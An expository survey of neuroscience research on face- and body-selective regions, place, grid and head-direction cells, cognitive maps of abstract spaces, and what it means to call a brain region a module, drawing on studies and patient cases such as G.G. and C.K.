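These numbers count against the idea of neatly separated compartments, although the test is strict for faces, because a site that processed only faces might well respond to a pair of eyes and therefore fail. Each electrode was also 2.2 millimetres across and recorded the combined activity of many cells. At ten locations, the responses to faces, eyes and bodies faded at different rates from one electrode to the next, which implies different patterns of active cells even where the total response at one electrode was similar.

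### Face patches in macaques

Recordings from single cells can show what scans and surface electrodes miss. In 2003 Doris Tsao and colleagues scanned macaques with fMRI and found three patches in the temporal lobe that responded to faces and one that responded to bodies, which meant they could use the scans to guide an electrode. In 2006 Tsao's group reported recordings from the middle face patch of two monkeys as they looked at 96 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit, gadgets and scrambled patterns. Of the 320 cells that responded to any of the images, 97% were selective for faces. Some of these also responded weakly to round objects such as apples and clocks.

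Nearly all the cells in this patch are selective. If the human face area is built the same way, its index of 0.33 understates how selective its cells are. Kanwisher notes that large voxels and group averages both make selectivity look lower than it is, because they mix a region's signal with that of the surrounding tissue. It is less certain whether the human area corresponds to this patch, since researchers have far fewer recordings from single human cells.

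Researchers later found six face patches in each hemisphere of the macaque brain. In the rearmost patch, the earliest pulses of most cells depend mainly on an eye-like shape in one part of the visual field. Cells in the middle patches usually respond to a face seen from a particular angle. In the patch furthest forward, many cells respond to the same individual from almost any angle. The patches therefore seem to form a rough sequence, with cells responding first to a feature, then to a view of a face, and then to an individual.

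### Faces as positions along axes

A cell that fires for faces might still carry very little information about whose face it is. To study this problem, Le Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers in 2017, 25 for its shape (where the features lie) and 25 for its appearance (the pattern of light and dark once every face has been stretched to the same shape). Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional space, with the average face at the centre. They generated 2,000 faces from such numbers and recorded how 205 cells in the middle and front patches responded to them.

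The firing rates followed a simple rule. Each cell had one direction in the space, its axis, and its rate rose roughly in a straight line as a face moved along it. Changes at right angles to the axis had almost no effect. In symbols,

$$r = b + g\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the position of the face, $\mathbf{a}$ is the cell's axis, $b$ is its rate for the average face and $g$ is how steeply the rate rises. The product $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the position of the face along the axis. To compute it, multiply each number in $\mathbf{a}$ by the matching number in $\mathbf{x}$ and add up the results.

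For example, a two-dimensional space can describe each face by its width and its brightness, in that order, both relative to the average. Two cells each have $b = 20$ and $g = 5$. The first cell's axis is (0.6, 0.8), and the second's is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first.

| Face | Position | Rate of first cell | Rate of second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | 20 | 20 |
| A | (2, 1) | 30 | 25 |
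| B | (0.4, 2.2) | 30 | 15 |

For face A, the first cell's position along its axis is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the cell fires at 20 + 5 × 2 = 30. Face B is narrower and brighter, but its position is also 2, so the first cell fires at the same rate. The second cell fires at a different rate for each face.

The face can also be calculated from the firing rates. Rates of 30 and 25 mean that the face lies 2 units along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to 1 × (0.8, −0.6) gives (2, 1), which is face A. With 50 dimensions and no noise, 50 cells with suitably different axes would be enough to recover any face. Chang and Tsao did this with real recordings and produced pictures that closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen.

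A line cell fires fastest at one angle and more slowly on either side of it. A face cell that follows the axis rule instead fires faster as a face becomes more extreme along its axis, at least until the cell reaches its limit. Chang and Tsao tested this rule against an older idea, that each cell stores one face and fires according to how similar a new face is to it. They constructed faces that looked very different but had the same position on a cell's axis, and the cell fired at nearly the same rate for all of them, as the axis rule predicts. The rule doesn't account for all the variation in a cell's firing, and it was tested mainly on faces generated from the same 50 numbers.

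Macaques have no language, so a brain can evidently distinguish a very large number of individuals without it. That gives step 1 solid support for one ability, although people share this ability, like line detection, with other animals. The rule is a sum of products, which artificial networks routinely compute, so face patches do not in principle prevent a machine from doing the same job.

### Regions for bodies

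In 2001 Paul Downing, Kanwisher and colleagues described a region on the side of the brain that responded strongly to photographs of bodies and body parts, and weakly to faces and objects. They named it the extrastriate body area. The images they used for comparison included jointed objects, which bend somewhat as limbs do, and stick figures with their lines rearranged. According to Kanwisher, the region responds equally to a photograph of a hand, one of a whole person or animal, and a stick figure. These images share few lines or colours, so simple visual features explain the response poorly. The region seems to be more involved in recognising a body's form or identity than in working out what the body is doing.

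A second region, the fusiform body area, is next to the fusiform face area and partly overlaps it in ordinary scans. For some time this made it look as if the face area also responded to bodies. In 2005, Rebecca Schwarzlose, Chris Baker and Kanwisher used smaller voxels, which measured 1.4 by 1.4 by 2 millimetres instead of 3.1 by 3.1 by 4, so each held about a tenth as many neurons. After setting aside the voxels that responded to both categories, they found one area selective for faces and a neighbouring one selective for bodies.

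The two body regions also differ in how they respond to parts of the body. In 2007 John Taylor, Alison Wiggett and Downing showed people pictures of fingers, hands, arms, torsos and whole bodies. The response of the extrastriate area grew gradually as the pictures showed more of the body. The fusiform area had little preference for fingers or hands over comparable objects, but its selectivity rose sharply for larger parts. The extrastriate area may analyse the parts of a body while the fusiform area deals more with the whole, though a difference in average response is only indirect evidence of what a region computes.

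### Sensing one's own body

Kanwisher reports that the extrastriate body area is more involved in perceiving other people's bodies than one's own. People rarely need to look at a hand to know it is theirs. That sense depends on touch, balance and signals from the joints and muscles, as well as sight.

The rubber hand illusion shows how the brain combines sight, touch and the sense of where the limbs are. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen seated ten people with their left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber arm in view on the table. For ten minutes the experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small paintbrushes, matching the timing as closely as they could. People said they seemed to feel the brush they could see, and most described the rubber hand as if it were their own. In a second experiment, people closed their eyes after the stroking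 and moved their right hand under the table until it seemed level with the left. They missed towards the rubber hand, and missed by more if they had felt the illusion for longer. The illusion was much weaker when the two brushes were out of time.

Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues produced the rubber hand illusion in a scanner in 2004. Activity rose in the premotor cortex, a frontal area that helps plan movements, when the brushes moved together and the rubber hand lay in a natural position. It rose more in people who reported a stronger illusion. But in 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues found that people who respond readily to suggestion also report stronger illusions, so expectation may cause part of the effect.

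Electrical stimulation of the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, can cause a more dramatic disturbance. In 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues described a woman with epilepsy who had electrodes on the right side of her brain. A weak current near this junction made her feel that she was sinking into the bed or falling. When the doctors increased the current, she saw herself lying in bed from above, although she could see only her legs and lower trunk. When she looked directly at her legs during stimulation, they seemed to shorten. Dirk De Ridder and colleagues reported a second case in 2007, a man with an electrode implanted to treat ringing in his ears. Stimulation made him feel that he was about half a metre behind his body and to the left, but he didn't see his body from outside.

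These experiences suggest that the brain has to produce the sense of being located in one's own body, and that this process can go wrong when this area isn't working normally. But they come from very few patients, and a current can affect regions some distance from the electrode. In 17 of 20 people, Marvi and colleagues found a region in the right temporo-parietal junction that responds more to stories about someone's false belief than to stories about an out-of-date photograph. The junction covers several centimetres of cortex, so finding both effects there doesn't prove that the same cells keep track of one's own body and of other people's thoughts.

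It is debatable whether a sense of one's own body counts as intelligent under step 1. Someone who briefly loses this sense can still reason and describe what is happening, as Blanke's patient did. The sense is a better example of how much the brain does outside language than of what makes people intelligent.

### What the regions compute

A localiser shows where a region is and which inputs raise its activity, but not how the region turns a picture into a recognised person. In 2010 Kanwisher listed open questions about the fusiform face area, including what information it extracts, what computations it performs and which other regions it connects to. The area was known to be sensitive to eyes, noses and mouths, to their arrangement and to hair. Its response changed less when a face moved to a new position than when it turned to a new angle.

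The axis code is a partial answer to the question for macaques. It describes what the cells' firing rates convey, but not how the brain calculates a position along an axis from the responses of cells that detect short lines, or how other regions use that position to retrieve a name or a memory. It also may not fully apply to people. Rossion and colleagues think the macaque is a limited model of human face recognition, which is one reason they record from patients.

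There is also some doubt about whether face patches represent faces specifically. In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Tsao and colleagues proposed that the macaque's temporal lobe contains a map of objects in general, in which cells code an object's position along axes that apply to all kinds of things. On this account, the face patches are the part of the map for compact objects that look alive, and the body patches are the part for objects that look alive and have projecting limbs. This would explain the small responses to apples and clocks in the middle face patch, since its cells would code for roundness as well as for faces.

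## Regions and cells for places and spatial orientation

To find the way home, a person has to recognise the scene in view, know which way they are facing, and know where they are on a mental map that includes places out of sight. The first two abilities depend heavily on areas of cortex that researchers locate with scans, much as they locate the face area. Most of what researchers know about the third comes from recordings from electrodes in rats' brains. Some researchers think the same brain systems also help people think about things that have no location, such as the meanings of words.

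### The parahippocampal place area

In 1998 Russell Epstein and Kanwisher described an area on the underside of the brain that responded strongly to pictures of scenes, weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. They named it the parahippocampal place area. Volunteers only had to look at the pictures, so the response did not depend on a task. But a picture of a room usually contains more objects than a picture of a chair, so the area might have been responding to the number of objects in view. Epstein and Kanwisher tested this by showing the parts of the rooms separately.

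| Picture | Response of the area |
|---|---|
| Furnished room | Strong |
| The same room, empty | As strong as for the furnished room |
| The furniture alone, on a blank background | Less than half as strong as for the empty room |
| Room with its surfaces rearranged so that they no longer enclose a space | Weaker than for the intact room |

Images of bare walls and a floor were enough to activate the parahippocampal place area, but images of furniture without them were not. Epstein and Kanwisher concluded that the area encodes the geometry of the surroundings. Kanwisher reports that it also responds to scenes built from Lego and to places people imagine with their eyes closed. She compares this sensitivity to geometry with the behaviour of disoriented rats and infants, which rely on the shape of a room to get their bearings.

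The area almost certainly exists. *Selective activations and functional connectivities to the sight of faces* confirmed in 956 people that it responds more strongly to scenes than to faces, body parts and tools. Its response may not depend on geometry alone, though. *Scene-Selectivity and Retinotopy in Medial Parietal Cortex* cites evidence that it responds more strongly to images in the upper half of the visual field, so its response depends partly on where an image falls on the retina.

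### The occipital place area and the retrosplenial region

Two other regions respond more strongly to scenes than to other images. The occipital place area, towards the back of the brain on its outer side, responds more to the lower half of the visual field and seems to process what a scene looks like. The retrosplenial region, on the inner surface where the two hemispheres face each other, has more to do with direction and memory for places.

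According to *Preferential signal pathways during the perception and imagery of familiar scenes*, the retrosplenial region is well placed to translate between directions relative to the viewer and directions on a map. Someone facing east who sees a church on their left can infer that it lies to the north. If they turn to face west, the church will be on their right but still to the north. An object's map direction equals the viewer's heading plus the object's angle from straight ahead. A person who doesn't know their heading could therefore see the church and still not know which way to walk.

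In 1997 Nobuyoshi Takahashi and colleagues described three people who, after bleeding in the right retrosplenial region, still recognised familiar buildings and landscapes but could not work out the direction from one place to another. One of them, a taxi driver, could tell where he was from the buildings but did not know which way to drive.

Other patients have the opposite problem. In 1955, Christopher Pallis described a man who could picture exactly where places were but did not recognise them when he got there. He found his way by memorising the route and counting the turnings. Doctors call both problems topographical disorientation. Damage in or near the parahippocampal place area often causes the kind Pallis described and can also make it hard to learn the layout of a new place. Pallis's patient also had trouble with faces and colours, because a stroke rarely damages only one small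 region. Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of patient suggests that recognising a scene and knowing one's heading depend on partly different tissue. These patients could also explain their difficulty in words, so intact language was evidently not enough to find the way.

Strokes confined to the occipital place area are rarer still, and the best evidence about it comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. In 2013 Daniel Dilks and colleagues found that stimulating this area made people worse at telling scenes apart, but not at telling faces apart. In 2016 Joshua Julian and colleagues found that stimulating it impaired people's memory for where objects lay relative to the walls of a virtual arena, but not relative to a landmark inside the arena.

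### Place cells and head-direction cells

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from 76 of its cells in rats moving freely on a platform. Eight of the cells fired only, or mostly, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing a particular way. Later work showed that in open spaces many of these cells, called place cells, fire in one spot whichever way the animal faces. In a different room, a place cell may fire in an unrelated spot or stop firing.

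Neighbouring place cells do not fire at neighbouring locations, so their arrangement in the hippocampus does not form a map of the surroundings that a scanner could detect. As with the cells that detect lines, a voxel's total signal would change little as the animal walked around.

James Ranck found head-direction cells in rats in 1984, in an area next to the hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat's head points within about 45 degrees of one preferred direction, wherever the rat is. Ranck, Jeffrey Taube and Robert Muller recorded from these cells in a cylinder with a white card on the wall. When they moved the card around the wall, the preferred directions turned by nearly the same angle. The cells therefore track heading relative to landmarks, rather than to magnetic north as a compass does.

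### Grid cells

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the input to the hippocampus. As a rat ran about a large enclosure, each grid cell fired at many separate points, which formed a lattice of equilateral triangles. Researchers call the pattern hexagonal because each point has six neighbours at equal distances.

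Three sets of parallel waves, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to such a pattern:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1.5 + \sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(\mathbf{k}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c})\big)}{4.5}$$

Here $g$ is the firing rate as a share of its maximum, $\mathbf{x}$ is the animal's position and $\mathbf{c}$ is one of the cell's firing points. Each $\mathbf{k}_j$ gives the direction of one set of waves, and its length is $4\pi/(\sqrt{3}\,a)$, where $a$ is the distance between neighbouring firing points. At a firing point all three cosines are 1, so $g$ is 1. Halfway to the next firing point two of them are −1 and the third is 1, so $g$ falls to 0.11. In the middle of a triangle formed by three neighbouring firing points, all three cosines are −0.5, so $g$ is 0. The formula describes the pattern but doesn't explain how the brain produces it.

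A grid cell fires at many points, so its activity alone cannot show which of them the rat has reached. Neighbouring cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but shifted relative to one another, so together they fix the rat's position within one repeat of the pattern. Cells elsewhere in the entorhinal cortex have wider spacings, and combining their activity with that of the first group can show which repeat the rat is in. For example, on a straight track, one group of cells might repeat every 30 centimetres and another every 40. If the rat is 10 centimetres past a repeat in the first group's pattern, it could be at 10, 40, 70 or 100 centimetres. If it is also 30 centimetres past a repeat in the second group's pattern, it could be at 30, 70 or 110. Only 70 fits both, and the combination does not recur for another 120 centimetres.

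### Updating a position from speed and heading

An animal can keep track of where it is without seeing any landmarks, by adding up its own movements. This is called path integration. With speed $v$ and heading $\theta$, the position after a short time $\Delta t$ is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + v\,\Delta t\cos\theta, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + v\,\Delta t\sin\theta$$

In the following example, a person leaves home and walks at 1 metre per second, first due east and then 60 degrees to the left of east. Distances are in metres.

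| Stage | Heading | Time | Change in (x, y) | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | (0, 0) |
| First leg | 0° | 40 s | (40, 0) | (40, 0) |
| Second leg | 60° | 20 s | (10, 17.3) | (50, 17.3) |

Home is now $\sqrt{50^2 + 17.3^2}$, or 52.9 metres away. The straight line from home to this position runs at 19 degrees, so the walker should head back at 199 degrees, along a path they have never taken. But if their sense of heading was wrong by 5 degrees throughout, their estimated position is off by 4.6 metres. Carboncopies' *Dynamic Reference Frames in the Brain's Internal Map* explains that such errors build up without landmarks to correct them.

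Horst and Marie-Luise Mittelstaedt demonstrated the behaviour in gerbils in 1980. A mother that had searched for her pups in the dark went more or less straight back to the nest. If the experimenters turned the platform under her too slowly for her to notice, she missed the nest by about the angle they had turned it.

Head-direction cells could supply $\theta$ for this calculation, and grid cells are the leading candidates for storing the result. Grid cells' lattices persist in the dark, but carrying a rodent instead of letting it walk disrupts them. This fits the idea that the cells need signals from the animal's own movement, but it doesn't prove that they perform the sum. There are still competing models of how a network of cells would do it.

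### Evidence for these cells in people

A few epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes have played navigation games while researchers recorded from their brain cells. In 2003 Arne Ekstrom and colleagues recorded 317 cells in seven patients who drove a taxi around a virtual town. Some cells in the hippocampus fired at particular locations, while cells in the parahippocampal region tended to respond to views of particular landmarks. In 2013 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported grid-like firing in 14 patients, in the entorhinal cortex and in the cingulate cortex, which is nearer the midline. The patients were in bed and moved only on a screen, so the recordings are a poor test of cells whose firing depends on head turning or walking.

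The human hippocampus seems necessary for learning the layout of a new place, but not for navigating one learned long ago. E.P., a man who lost nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides, could not learn his way around the neighbourhood he had moved to. But Edmond Teng and Larry Squire found in 1999 that he could still work out routes, including detours, through the area where he grew up, and did so as well as people his age who had also grown up there. E.P. also forgot new facts and events of every kind, which suggests that the hippocampus has a broader role than the spatial one the rat recordings might imply.

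Because direct recordings are so rare, most claims about human grid cells depend on an indirect fMRI signal. Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess introduced it in 2010 with 42 volunteers, a number that Discover gives in an account of the work. The volunteers moved around a virtual arena and put objects back where they had found them. Grid cells near one another share an orientation, so the researchers predicted that activity would be higher when people moved along the lattice than when they cut across it. There are six directions along a lattice, 60 degrees apart. The prediction for movement in direction $\phi$ is

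$$B(\phi) = b + A\cos 6(\phi - \phi_0)$$

where $B$ is the fMRI signal, $b$ is its average, $A$ is the size of the effect and $\phi_0$ is the orientation of the person's lattice.

The researchers estimated $\phi_0$ from half of the data and tested the prediction on the other half. If $\phi_0$ is 10 degrees, the signal should peak at 10, 70, 130 degrees and so on, and dip at 40, 100 and 160. The volunteers' entorhinal cortex showed this six-fold pattern, most clearly on the right, but not a four-fold or eight-fold one. Parts of the parietal and frontal lobes also showed the six-fold pattern. *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation* reports the same pattern in people who only imagined moving, and *Compromised Grid-Cell-like Representations in Old Age* reports that it is weaker in older adults.

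The grid-like signal doesn't always appear. Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 110 people, 80 of them under 40. By their calculation, the results were seven to nine times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also estimated each voxel's orientation separately in two halves of the data. The two estimates were within 15 degrees of each other 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance for a pattern that repeats every 60 degrees. A seven-fold pattern, which no theory of grid cells predicts, was stronger than any six-fold one.

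Their volunteers watched the movement passively instead of steering, which might explain the failure, since passive transport disrupts rodents' grid cells. But *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space* reports evidence against this explanation: the signal appeared while people watched someone else navigate, and was not significant in the entorhinal cortex when they retraced the path themselves.

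### Maps of things that have no location

Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Maps Out Ideas and Memories Like Spaces* traces the idea of a "cognitive map" to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who proposed it in the 1940s to explain how rats find new shortcuts in mazes. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens tested whether people use such a map for knowledge that isn't about space, using drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could grow or shrink. Each drawing can be plotted as a point on a plane, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other, so a change in the bird's shape corresponds to movement in some direction across the plane.

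The study's 28 volunteers first spent several hours learning which bird shapes went with which Christmas symbols (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *how the brain makes sense with mental maps*, 2016; Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves, *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, 2020). In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol that went with the shape it would have reached. The fMRI signal had the six-fold pattern, but it varied with direction on the plane of bird shapes instead of direction on the ground. The pattern appeared in much the same regions as during virtual navigation.

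If the same cells produce both signals, people use navigation cells to think about birds, and perhaps about much else. This would strengthen step 1 of the argument considerably, because comparing things by their properties and predicting a result is closer to reasoning than detecting edges or recognising faces, which are arguably just perception.

Later studies found similar signals in other abstract spaces, though not always in the same place.

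| Study | Abstract space | Six-fold signal |
|---|---|---|
| *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* | Newly learned concepts | In the entorhinal cortex |
| *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* | Values of options in a choice | In the entorhinal cortex |
| *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* | Characters' social traits | "Incomplete evidence" in entorhinal and prefrontal cortex |
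| Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* | Emotions, by pleasantness and intensity | In the prefrontal cortex, not the entorhinal cortex |
| Kaya and colleagues | Vowel sounds | Not found |

Ma and Kragel showed 18 people faces that changed expression and pairs of phrases that described a change of feeling. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, activity patterns were slightly more alike for pairs of changes whose directions differed by a multiple of 60 degrees, with an average correlation of 0.080 compared with 0.073 for other pairs. An orientation estimated from the phrases also predicted the pattern for faces, which suggests a map of emotions that does not depend on words or pictures alone. When they derived the map from ratings of emotion categories instead, the prediction worked from phrases to faces but not from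 faces to phrases.

The failure with vowels is easier to discount. Kaya and colleagues played 22 Italian speakers 30 gliding vowel sounds, each moving in a different direction through the plane of the two frequencies that distinguish most vowels. They recorded with electrodes on the scalp, which pick up little from a structure as deep as the entorhinal cortex. Constantinescu (2016), in *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain*, notes that the entorhinal cortex was also unusually difficult to image with a scanner, and that the bird study's map combines specially cleaned data from that area with data from the rest of the brain that had not been cleaned in the same way.

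### Whether the signal comes from grid cells

The scattered results matter more because it is unclear how grid cells produce a six-fold signal. A voxel contains cells whose lattices have every possible shift, and averaging the formula for $g$ over all shifts cancels the cosines and leaves 1/3 at every point. The total activity of ordinary grid cells should then be constant, whichever way someone moves.

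*Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* concludes from simulations that the best explanation for the six-fold signal is a set of grid cells that also fire most at headings aligned with the grid lattice. In *Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?*, Almog, Navarro Schroeder and Doan tested this against recordings from rats and found that such cells did not produce the signal. They did find a six-fold pattern in how much the firing varied, but not in its average level. They argue that the standard analysis is insensitive to grid firing itself and can yield false positives. Until this is resolved, a six-fold signal in the prefrontal cortex is weak evidence for grid cells there, and even weaker evidence that a person is using them to think about birds or emotions.

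*The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* reports a result that doesn't rely on six-fold patterns. When people compared word meanings, activity in the retrosplenial cortex fell each time the comparison repeated a direction in the space of meanings. So an area that helps people keep their bearings also distinguishes directions between concepts.

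Even if the brain does represent a task as a map, it may not use that map to reason. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people who had learned a task quickly transferred what they knew to a rotated version of it. The grid-like signal in the parietal lobe took longer to rotate, so it can hardly have caused the quick transfer. The tasks in this research are also unusually map-like. Each has two continuous features, and most involve long practice or deliberate tracking of changes along both. Working out who is whose cousin, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises, has no obvious equivalent of moving in a particular direction.

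Step 1 faces a further difficulty because it is about regions *specialised* for something other than language. The more kinds of knowledge the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex handle, the less sense it makes to call them specialised for space. *Spatialization of Time in the Entorhinal-Hippocampal System* describes cells there that fire at successive moments in a gap between events, and argues that the system organises information along dimensions of any sort. Such a system would still not be a language system, since rats have one. But it would support step 1 as a general-purpose system, rather than as one of many regions that each do a single job.

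### Shared with rats

The scene regions belong to the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. The hippocampus lies outside the neocortex and has a simpler structure, and the entorhinal cortex is a transitional area between the two. Some head-direction cells are in the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, rather than in the cortex. Kransberg and colleagues cite recordings of grid cells in rodents, bats and monkeys.

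The spatial systems of rodents and primates are only partly alike. *Mental Scene and Memory Construction and the Hippocampus* argues that the primate system mainly represents the place an animal is looking at, whereas the rodent system represents the place the animal occupies. Macaques have "spatial view" cells that respond to a particular part of a scene wherever the monkey is standing. A primate could use these cells to remember where it saw something without having been there.

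Like line detection, place and grid cells explain little of what sets people apart from other animals, but step 3 is about everything people do intelligently, so the overlap with rats helps the argument. A rat that takes a new shortcut, or a gerbil that heads straight for its nest in the dark, has worked out a direction from what it already knew, without words. People add language to this ability when they give directions or read a street sign. *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that fully understanding a description of a place involves passing information from the language regions to those for scenes and navigation. This assumes that the language regions cannot build a mental map of the place by themselves.

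## What makes a brain region a module

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun called the fusiform face area a "module" in the subtitle of their 1997 paper. Researchers have argued about the word ever since, partly because they mean different things by it. A region that responds most strongly to faces might also respond to chairs, be unnecessary for recognising faces, or depend at every step on information from the rest of the brain.

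### Five senses of "module"

The word can make at least five separate claims about a region. The table applies them to the face area.

| Sense | Claim about the face area | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responds most to X | Faces raise its activity more than anything else does | Another category that raises it as much |
| Responds only to X | Nothing but faces raises its activity | A reliable response to shoes |
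| Needed for X | People recognise faces worse without it | Normal face recognition after its loss |
| Needed only for X | People without it do everything else as well as before | Trouble with cars after its loss |
| Works without access to other information | Its result depends only on the image and on what it stores itself | A change in its result when the viewer's beliefs change |

A brain region might respond most to faces, respond only to faces, be needed for perceiving faces, or be needed only for perceiving faces. Responding only to faces implies responding most to them, and being needed only for faces implies being needed for them, but otherwise none of these claims implies another. Scans have shown many times that the face area responds most to faces. The claim that it responds only to faces is false if taken literally, because objects also raise the area's signal, and even single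 cells in macaque face patches sometimes respond to objects.

Brain scans cannot show that a person needs a particular region for a task. In most people, the right fusiform body area responds most to bodies. A patient known as Galen lacked this area after damage to his right fusiform gyrus, yet he had no lasting trouble perceiving bodies. He evidently did not need it, perhaps because other brain regions that respond to bodies served the same function.

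Engineers use "module" in yet another way. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes typical modules as specialised, largely autonomous, and able to exchange information when necessary. This is less strict than the fifth sense, which allows a module no outside help while it is working.

### Fodor's nine criteria

The fifth sense comes from Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of mental modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system counts as a module if it has most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important is informational encapsulation, meaning the system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on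 their ends point in opposite directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them, so the visual system apparently cannot use what the viewer now knows.

Fodor thought face recognition was a plausible example of a system with a narrow subject matter. Face recognition also has other features of a module, some more clearly than others.

| Feature | Meaning | Does face recognition have it? |
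|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow class of inputs | Largely, though critics disagree |
| Mandatory operation | It starts by itself when the input appears | Probably |
| Limited central access | Its intermediate steps do not reach consciousness | Probably, since people can rarely say how they know a face |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | Yes |
| Encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere | Disputed |
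| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and cheap to compute | Probably |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has circuits of its own | Partly |
| Characteristic breakdown | It fails in a recognisable way | Yes, as prosopagnosia |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a regular schedule, with little teaching | Unsettled |

Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition*, argue that the face system meets the main criteria for a module, including encapsulation. Their evidence for encapsulation is that some people with prosopagnosia show signs of recognising a face without being aware of it. But encapsulation limits what information can enter a system, and this evidence concerns information that fails to leave the face system. The fusiform face area becomes more active when people imagine a face with their eyes closed, so signals from elsewhere in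 the brain do reach it. It is harder to tell whether those signals can change how it processes a face in view.

Fodor's criteria also apply to mental systems, which may occupy several patches of cortex. Angelini, Jacques and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, tested how closely the face regions depend on one another in a man with epilepsy who had electrodes on both sides of his brain. He watched a rapid series of pictures, every fifth one a face, while a current ran through one of four face-selective sites for ten seconds. The face-specific signal shrank at the stimulated site and at distant sites, towards the front of the temporal lobe and in the opposite hemisphere. This reduction spread backwards as well as forwards, although in many models each region only passes its results forward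 to the next. The response common to all the pictures hardly changed.

No single face region in this patient worked in isolation. The face regions as a group could still be fairly isolated from everything else, since the current did not affect general visual activity. The patient reported no change in what he saw. His brain may not be typical, because he was worse than average at matching both faces and cars before the electrodes went in.

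### The logic of double dissociation

If a stroke leaves someone unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, that does not prove that faces and objects have separate systems, because damage to a single system could produce the same result. For example, if one visual system had a capacity of 10, and recognising faces took 8 while recognising objects took 5, an injury that cut the capacity to 6 would abolish face recognition and spare object recognition.

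If recognising faces and recognising objects use one resource, and faces always need more of it, no injury to that resource could impair object recognition while sparing face recognition, because any capacity that is enough for faces is more than enough for objects. A patient who recognises faces but not objects therefore rules out every model of this kind. A double dissociation consists of one such patient and another who recognises objects but not faces.

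Patient G.G. developed prosopagnosia after damage to the right side of his brain, and researchers studied him in 24 experiments. He recognised other objects perfectly and quickly, even when he had to tell apart very similar ones. He could also see objects as wholes, but not individual faces. Most people find upside-down faces much harder to recognise than upright ones, but turning a face over made no difference for G.G.

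### C.K., who recognised faces but not objects

The other half of the evidence comes from C.K., a history student who suffered a head injury in a road accident while jogging in 1988. His eyesight, language, memory and reasoning were normal when Moscovitch and colleagues studied him, and he finished his master's degree with tape recorders and a voice-activated computer. But he could no longer read normally or recognise most objects by sight. He could copy a drawing line by line without knowing what it showed. He mistook a pen in a marble stand for a trophy, and once left a cup of coffee untouched because he couldn't pick it out from the other containers on the desk.

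He had no such trouble with faces. He scored about as well as other people on face recognition tests, and at a university gym he recognised one of the researchers in the shower before the researcher recognised him.

| Test | C.K. | Comparison average |
|---|---|---|
| Naming or identifying famous faces, first set | 66 | 54 |
| The same, second set | 53 | 54 |
| Famous people photographed at unfamiliar ages (out of 50) | 32 | 30 |
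| Picking out the "parents" of computer-blended faces | 78 | 79 |
| Matching strangers' faces across angles and lighting (out of 54) | 49 | 45.6 |

C.K. also looked at pictures of faces made of objects. He saw the face at once but, unlike other people, was rarely aware of the objects. Moscovitch and colleagues take this as a sign that the face system starts up whenever its conditions are met and that its output describes only a face.

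But he did far worse than other people when a face was upside down, or in pieces with the eyes, nose and mouth out of place. He could not even recognise upside-down cartoon characters, which the others found very easy. Moscovitch and colleagues conclude that the face system deals with upright, intact faces, and that people also need the object system to recognise faces that are upside down or in pieces.

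### What the patients cannot prove

Together, the cases of G.G. and C.K. refute the idea that faces are just harder to recognise than objects, but they do not show where the face system is. C.K.'s scans showed no damage except a hint of thinning on both sides, so his case separates face recognition from object recognition without linking either to a particular area of cortex.

These findings also do not prove that the spared system is specifically for faces. It might handle anything that people see as a whole instead of part by part. Moscovitch and colleagues report that C.K. also did badly with simple solid shapes and with "greebles", invented creatures whose parts always have the same arrangement, as a face's do. They judged that the evidence favoured a face module but was not conclusive, because nobody had satisfactorily defined what it means to see something other than a face "as a whole".

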